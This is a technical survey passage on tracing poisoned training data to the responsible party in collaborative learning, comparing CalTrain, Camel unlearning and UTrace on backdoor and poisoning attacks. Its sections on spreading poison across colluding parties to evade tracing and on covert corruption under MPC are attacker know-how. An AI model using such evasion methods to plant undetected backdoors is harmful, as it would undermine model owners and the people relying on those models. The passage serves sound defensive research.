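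Gu and colleagues tested this on a face-recognition model with a backdoor. A stamp in the corner of a photograph made the model identify anybody as the actor A. J. Buckley. For a stamped photograph of the director Ridley Scott, the nine closest training images were all poisoned. For a stamped photograph of the actress Eleanor Tomlinson, the nine included three pictures of women that the original dataset had wrongly labelled as Buckley. The search finds labelling mistakes as well as attacks, so somebody still has to decide whether the data's owner was careless or dishonest. The paper doesn't report how often the search would point to an innocent party.

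CalTrain lets the server see the labels, which in a hospital's data could be diagnoses, and it doesn't address side channels. Only the network's first layers run in the enclave, and the rest run outside it on faster hardware. Training took 6% to 22% longer, depending on how many layers were inside. Gu and colleagues argue that the operator can't reconstruct records from their fingerprints without the first layers. But every party receives the whole model, so a party colluding with the operator could supply those layers.

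### Removing one party's data

Another approach is to retrain the model, leaving out one party at a time. If the mistake disappears when bank 4's records are missing, bank 4 is probably responsible. Full retraining would take too long in MPC, so Lycklama, Küchler and colleagues, in *Cryptographic Auditing for Collaborative Learning*, proposed tracing failures to a party with a system called Camel, which uses approximate unlearning. For each party, Camel briefly trains a copy of the finished model to give every label the same probability on that party's records. It then checks which of the altered models is least likely to repeat the mistake.

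Exact retraining fails if two parties hold the same poison. Suppose banks 4 and 7 both submit records that plant the same backdoor. If either bank's data is left out, the other's is enough to keep the backdoor working. All ten retrained models therefore make the mistake, and all ten banks look innocent. Rose and colleagues prove more generally that if some model fits both the clean and the poisoned data as well as possible, the best models for a mixture of the two are the same in any proportion, provided that some of each remains. Removing one copy of the poison changes only the proportion. The server could leave out groups of banks instead, but covering every group of up to four banks out of ten would take 385 retrained models.

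Contamination is harder to hide in this way because honest records contradict the false link, so the attackers need enough false records to outweigh them. In the earlier example with 1,800 honest single men, 20% of whom defaulted, the attackers need more than 1,080 false defaulters. If two banks supply 600 each, removing either one reverses the prediction, so both look responsible. A third bank supplying another 600 would hide all three, because 1,200 false defaulters would remain whichever bank the server left out.

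Camel's approximation copes better with duplicates than exact retraining does. Making the model uncertain about bank 4's poisoned records also makes it less certain about bank 7's identical ones. For a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in clean data, Rose and colleagues derive the probability of the attacker's label after unlearning as

q + s(1/C − q),

where q is the probability before, C is the number of labels and s is the share of the poison that the unlearned party holds. With ten labels and q close to 1, this gives:

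| Parties sharing the poison equally | Probability of the attacker's label after unlearning one of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 55% |
| 4 | 77.5% |

Unlearning an honest party leaves the probability near 100%, so even the smallest of these drops is visible. But an attacker can make the drop smaller by giving some of the poisoned records random labels. If the model originally gives the attacker's label a probability of only 30%, that label can still be the most likely of ten, and unlearning one of two guilty parties lowers its probability only to 20%.

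Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) report in *Poison Forensics* that an earlier tracing system for neural networks withstood four countermeasures designed to defeat it. Rose and colleagues' attacks against approximate unlearning were more successful.

### Comparing gradients

Rose and colleagues instead propose UTrace, which looks for training records that pushed the model towards the reported mistake, without removing any data.

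During training, the program saves intermediate states of the model, called checkpoints. Let gₜ(z) be the gradient for training record z at checkpoint t, and ĝₜ the gradient for the reported input with the wrong label that the model gave it. If the two point in the same direction, a training step on z also made the mistake more likely. The score of z is

I(z) = Σ ηₜ · (gₜ(z) · ĝₜ) / (|gₜ(z)| |ĝₜ|),

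where the sum runs over the checkpoints and ηₜ is the step size. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For example, if ĝₜ is (3, 4), a record with gradient (0.6, 0.8) gets a cosine of 1, although its gradient is only a fifth as long. One with gradient (4, −3) gets 0. Ignoring the length is useful because a false record that the model has already learned well has a very short gradient.

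A party's score is the average of its k highest record scores. Suppose 32 of a bank's 5,000 records are false and score 0.9, and the rest score 0. The average over the whole file would be less than 0.006, but with k = 32 it is 0.9. Rose and colleagues used k = 32 for images. Much smaller values missed some of the poison, and larger ones diluted it with honest records.

At a given checkpoint, a record's score doesn't depend on whether another party holds a copy, so two banks that submit the same false records both get high scores. This removes the main weakness of retraining, but the method assumes that fewer than half of the parties are dishonest.

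To save space, UTrace keeps gradients for only the last layer or two and compresses them with a random projection that roughly preserves their inner products. In the CIFAR-10 tests, this left 64 numbers per image at each checkpoint. For 50,000 images and 50 checkpoints, that is 160 million numbers, or 640 megabytes at four bytes each. The parties don't have to submit their records again for a trace.

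### How often it finds the right party

Rose and colleagues tested ten attacks on four datasets, which were CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), SST-2 (film reviews) and EMBER (features of harmless and malicious programs). In most tests, ten parties had a similar mix of data and between one and four were corrupt. They set the accusation threshold so that ordinary mistakes by clean models would produce false accusations 0.1% of the time.

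The table shows the share of corrupt parties that each method identified on CIFAR-10. Witches' Brew and Sleeper Agent make small changes to images without changing their labels. The first targets a single test image, and the second plants a backdoor.

| Attack | UTrace, 1 corrupt | UTrace, 4 corrupt | Unlearning, 1 corrupt | Unlearning, 4 corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a visible patch | 99.8% | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |
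| The same with noisy labels | 99.5% | 95.3% | 22.1% | 0% |
| Subpopulation attack | 72.2% | 24.0% | 92.1% | 1.6% |
| Witches' Brew | 50.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent | 35.3% | 0.2% | 79.4% | 9.4% |

In tests with ten parties, UTrace falsely accused honest parties at most 0.16% of the time. Unlearning's false accusation rate reached 2.5% on the ordinary patch backdoor, where its detection was otherwise perfect.

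UTrace is therefore reliable against conspicuous backdoors, but not against attacks that use correctly labelled data. Its results also varied on the other data. With four corrupt parties, it identified between 34% and 85% of them in the tests on film reviews. In the tests on programs, it identified 98% of them for one backdoor and under 2% for another.

The subpopulation attack is the most similar of these to contamination. Its low rate with four corrupt parties is partly due to the threshold, since UTrace still ranked the corrupt parties almost perfectly. If the method standardises each score against all ten parties, a single corrupt party can score three standard deviations above the average, but four with equal scores can be only 1.2 above it. An investigator could still use the ranking to decide whose records to check first.

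UTrace takes a long time to prepare when run in MPC. Computing the stored gradients for CIFAR-10 took 374 hours with a protocol that assumes the servers follow the rules, and 1,372 hours (about eight weeks) with one that protects against servers that don't. Camel's preparation took about twice as long. With the safer protocol, UTrace then took three to four minutes per trace on a local network and more than six hours over a simulated long-distance connection. Camel's traces were faster, taking 27 seconds and 73 minutes respectively.

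Tracing is also possible in federated learning. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) present what they call the first such method in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*.

### Whether anyone would report contamination

All these methods start from a mistake that somebody has noticed. If a face-recognition system labels a photo of Ridley Scott as A. J. Buckley, anyone who recognises either man can report the error. But a bank that rejects an unmarried man's loan application because of its model's prediction never learns whether he would have repaid, so nobody knows whether the rejection was a mistake. A victim of the contamination attack may therefore never have a clear error to investigate.

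It might instead notice a pattern, such as a sudden rise in rejections of single men. The server could help by comparing the joint model with each bank's local model and listing the groups on which they disagree most. But tracing would still require picking individual cases from the pattern. In the earlier example, the model predicted default for 345 of 1,500 single men, compared with 165 without the attack. Only about half of those 345 predictions come from the attack, so a traced rejection could easily be one that the model would have made without it.

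Tracing many cases and adding up the results should work better. In the earlier label-only attack, the ten banks' files contain 5,050 rejected single men, 1,000 of them from the dishonest bank. If CalTrain's search looks at nine of these men, and nothing else distinguishes them, on average about 1.8 will come from the dishonest bank and 0.8 from each of the others. That difference is hard to detect in one search but would be clear after a hundred. If the attacker instead adds 1,000 invented defaulters to the 360 real ones at the honest banks, about three quarters of the closest records will be the attacker's. UTrace might also benefit from combining cases, but tracing all 345 with the safer MPC protocol would take about 18 to 21 hours on a local network at the CIFAR-10 speeds.

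An honest party can also have an excess, as would the specialist hospital in the previous section, whose patients really are more often ill. With CalTrain's digests, the hospital could show that the laboratory reports match the records it submitted.

Unlimited tracing would also create a privacy problem. Someone who has a patient's record could report it as a mistake and see which hospital's data is closest. With CalTrain, a distance of zero would strongly suggest that this patient was in that hospital's file, which party-level membership privacy is supposed to hide. The parties could require joint approval for each search and name a hospital only when the evidence is strong. They would also have to protect the fingerprints or gradients for as long as the model is in use, since both come from private records.

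### Filtering four records in view of the host

A defence that runs inside an enclave also handles private records, so its memory accesses can leak information to the server's owner. The analysis from here on follows from the 2016 definition of data-obliviousness but is not in the published work.

Suppose a filter gives each of four records a suspicion score and excludes those above 0.5. The obvious program copies the acceptable records to a new list and trains on that list. A data-oblivious program keeps all four and writes a weight for each one, 0 for a suspicious record and 1 for any other:

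```
c = ogreater(score, 0.5)
weight = omove(c, 0, 1)
```

| Record | Score | Accesses when the program drops records | Accesses when it assigns weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | Read record 1, write to list | Read record 1, write weight |
| 2 | 0.9 | Read record 2 | Read record 2, write weight |
| 3 | 0.1 | Read record 3, write to list | Read record 3, write weight |
| 4 | 0.3 | Read record 4, write to list | Read record 4, write weight |

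In the first program, the missing write shows that the filter rejected record 2, and each training pass then reads only three records. In the second, every pass reads all four records regardless of their scores.

Both programs can train the same model. If the four gradients are 2, 10, 1 and 3, dropping the second gives an average of (2 + 1 + 3)/3 = 2. The weighted version computes (2 + 0 + 1 + 3)/3, where the divisor is the sum of the weights, and gets the same result. The weighted version should use omove to replace the rejected gradient with zero instead of multiplying it by its weight, because an attacker could submit a record with values so extreme that its gradient overflows to infinity. In floating-point arithmetic, zero times infinity gives an invalid number, which would ruin the model.

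Rejected records are often unusual, such as the record of a patient with a rare disease, so the first program may reveal sensitive information. It would also help an attacker who runs the server or colludes with its owner. For example, a dishonest bank could watch which of its false records pass the filter and submit more like them the next time the parties train the model.

Even the second program leaks information on processors with deterministic encryption. If the memory for the weights initially contains zeros, only record 2's ciphertext stays the same when the program writes the weights, which reveals that record 2's weight is zero. To prevent this, the program would have to store a changing counter with each weight.

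### Which defences leak most

Adversarial training should add little leakage. The joint model and the party predictor are both neural networks, which need few changes to become oblivious, and the server already knows which party each record belongs to. The parties must fix the number of passes in advance, and a text model must also hide which words it looks up.

The release policy needs a small change to make it oblivious. An ordinary program reads only the model it will send to a party, either the joint model or the party's local one, so the memory address reveals the choice. An oblivious program reads both and selects each parameter with omove. This takes one pass over the two models, which must have the same size.

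Konstantinov and Lampert's method weights whole parties, so it already avoids dropping records. FLEA, the filter that keeps six parties out of ten, would have to train on all ten files and give four of them zero weight. If the files are equal in size, the final training would take about 67% more work than training on six. Choosing the six takes little computation even with a sorting network, since there are only ten scores to sort.

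Defences that group or search individual records need more rewriting. A defence that clusters records could use the oblivious version of k-means. For a test that counts combinations of attributes, the running totals from HOLMES could be used. CalTrain's search would have to scan the fingerprints for every label, because scanning only one label's records reveals the model's prediction.

### Cheap computation on all parties' records

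Inside an enclave, a defence can use ordinary arithmetic on every party's plaintext data. In secure multi-party computation (MPC), by contrast, divisions and many activation functions are slow, as Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues (2025) note in *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC*. They also show that a dishonest participant can corrupt training undetected under the faster protocols, which assume that everyone follows the rules.

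UTrace should take seconds to run in an enclave, instead of the minutes or hours it takes in MPC. To save time in MPC, Rose and colleagues first selected 512 promising records per party with a simpler score and computed cosines only for those. This shortcut failed to select the relevant records on film reviews, so they had to omit it for that dataset. An enclave wouldn't need it. For 50,000 images and 50 checkpoints, the inner products take 160 million multiplications and the gradients' lengths take another 160 million, which a modern processor can do in about a second. To find each party's 32 highest scores obliviously, the program can keep a list of 32 and compare every score with every entry. With 5,000 records, that takes 160,000 comparisons.

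The preparation would be faster too. Gradients for the last layer require little more than a forward pass, and a backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward one, so computing them at fifty checkpoints would increase the work of the 30 training passes used for CIFAR-10 by roughly half. An enclave could also train FLEA's 90 comparison models, or retrain the joint model with one party left out at a time, at ordinary processor speeds.
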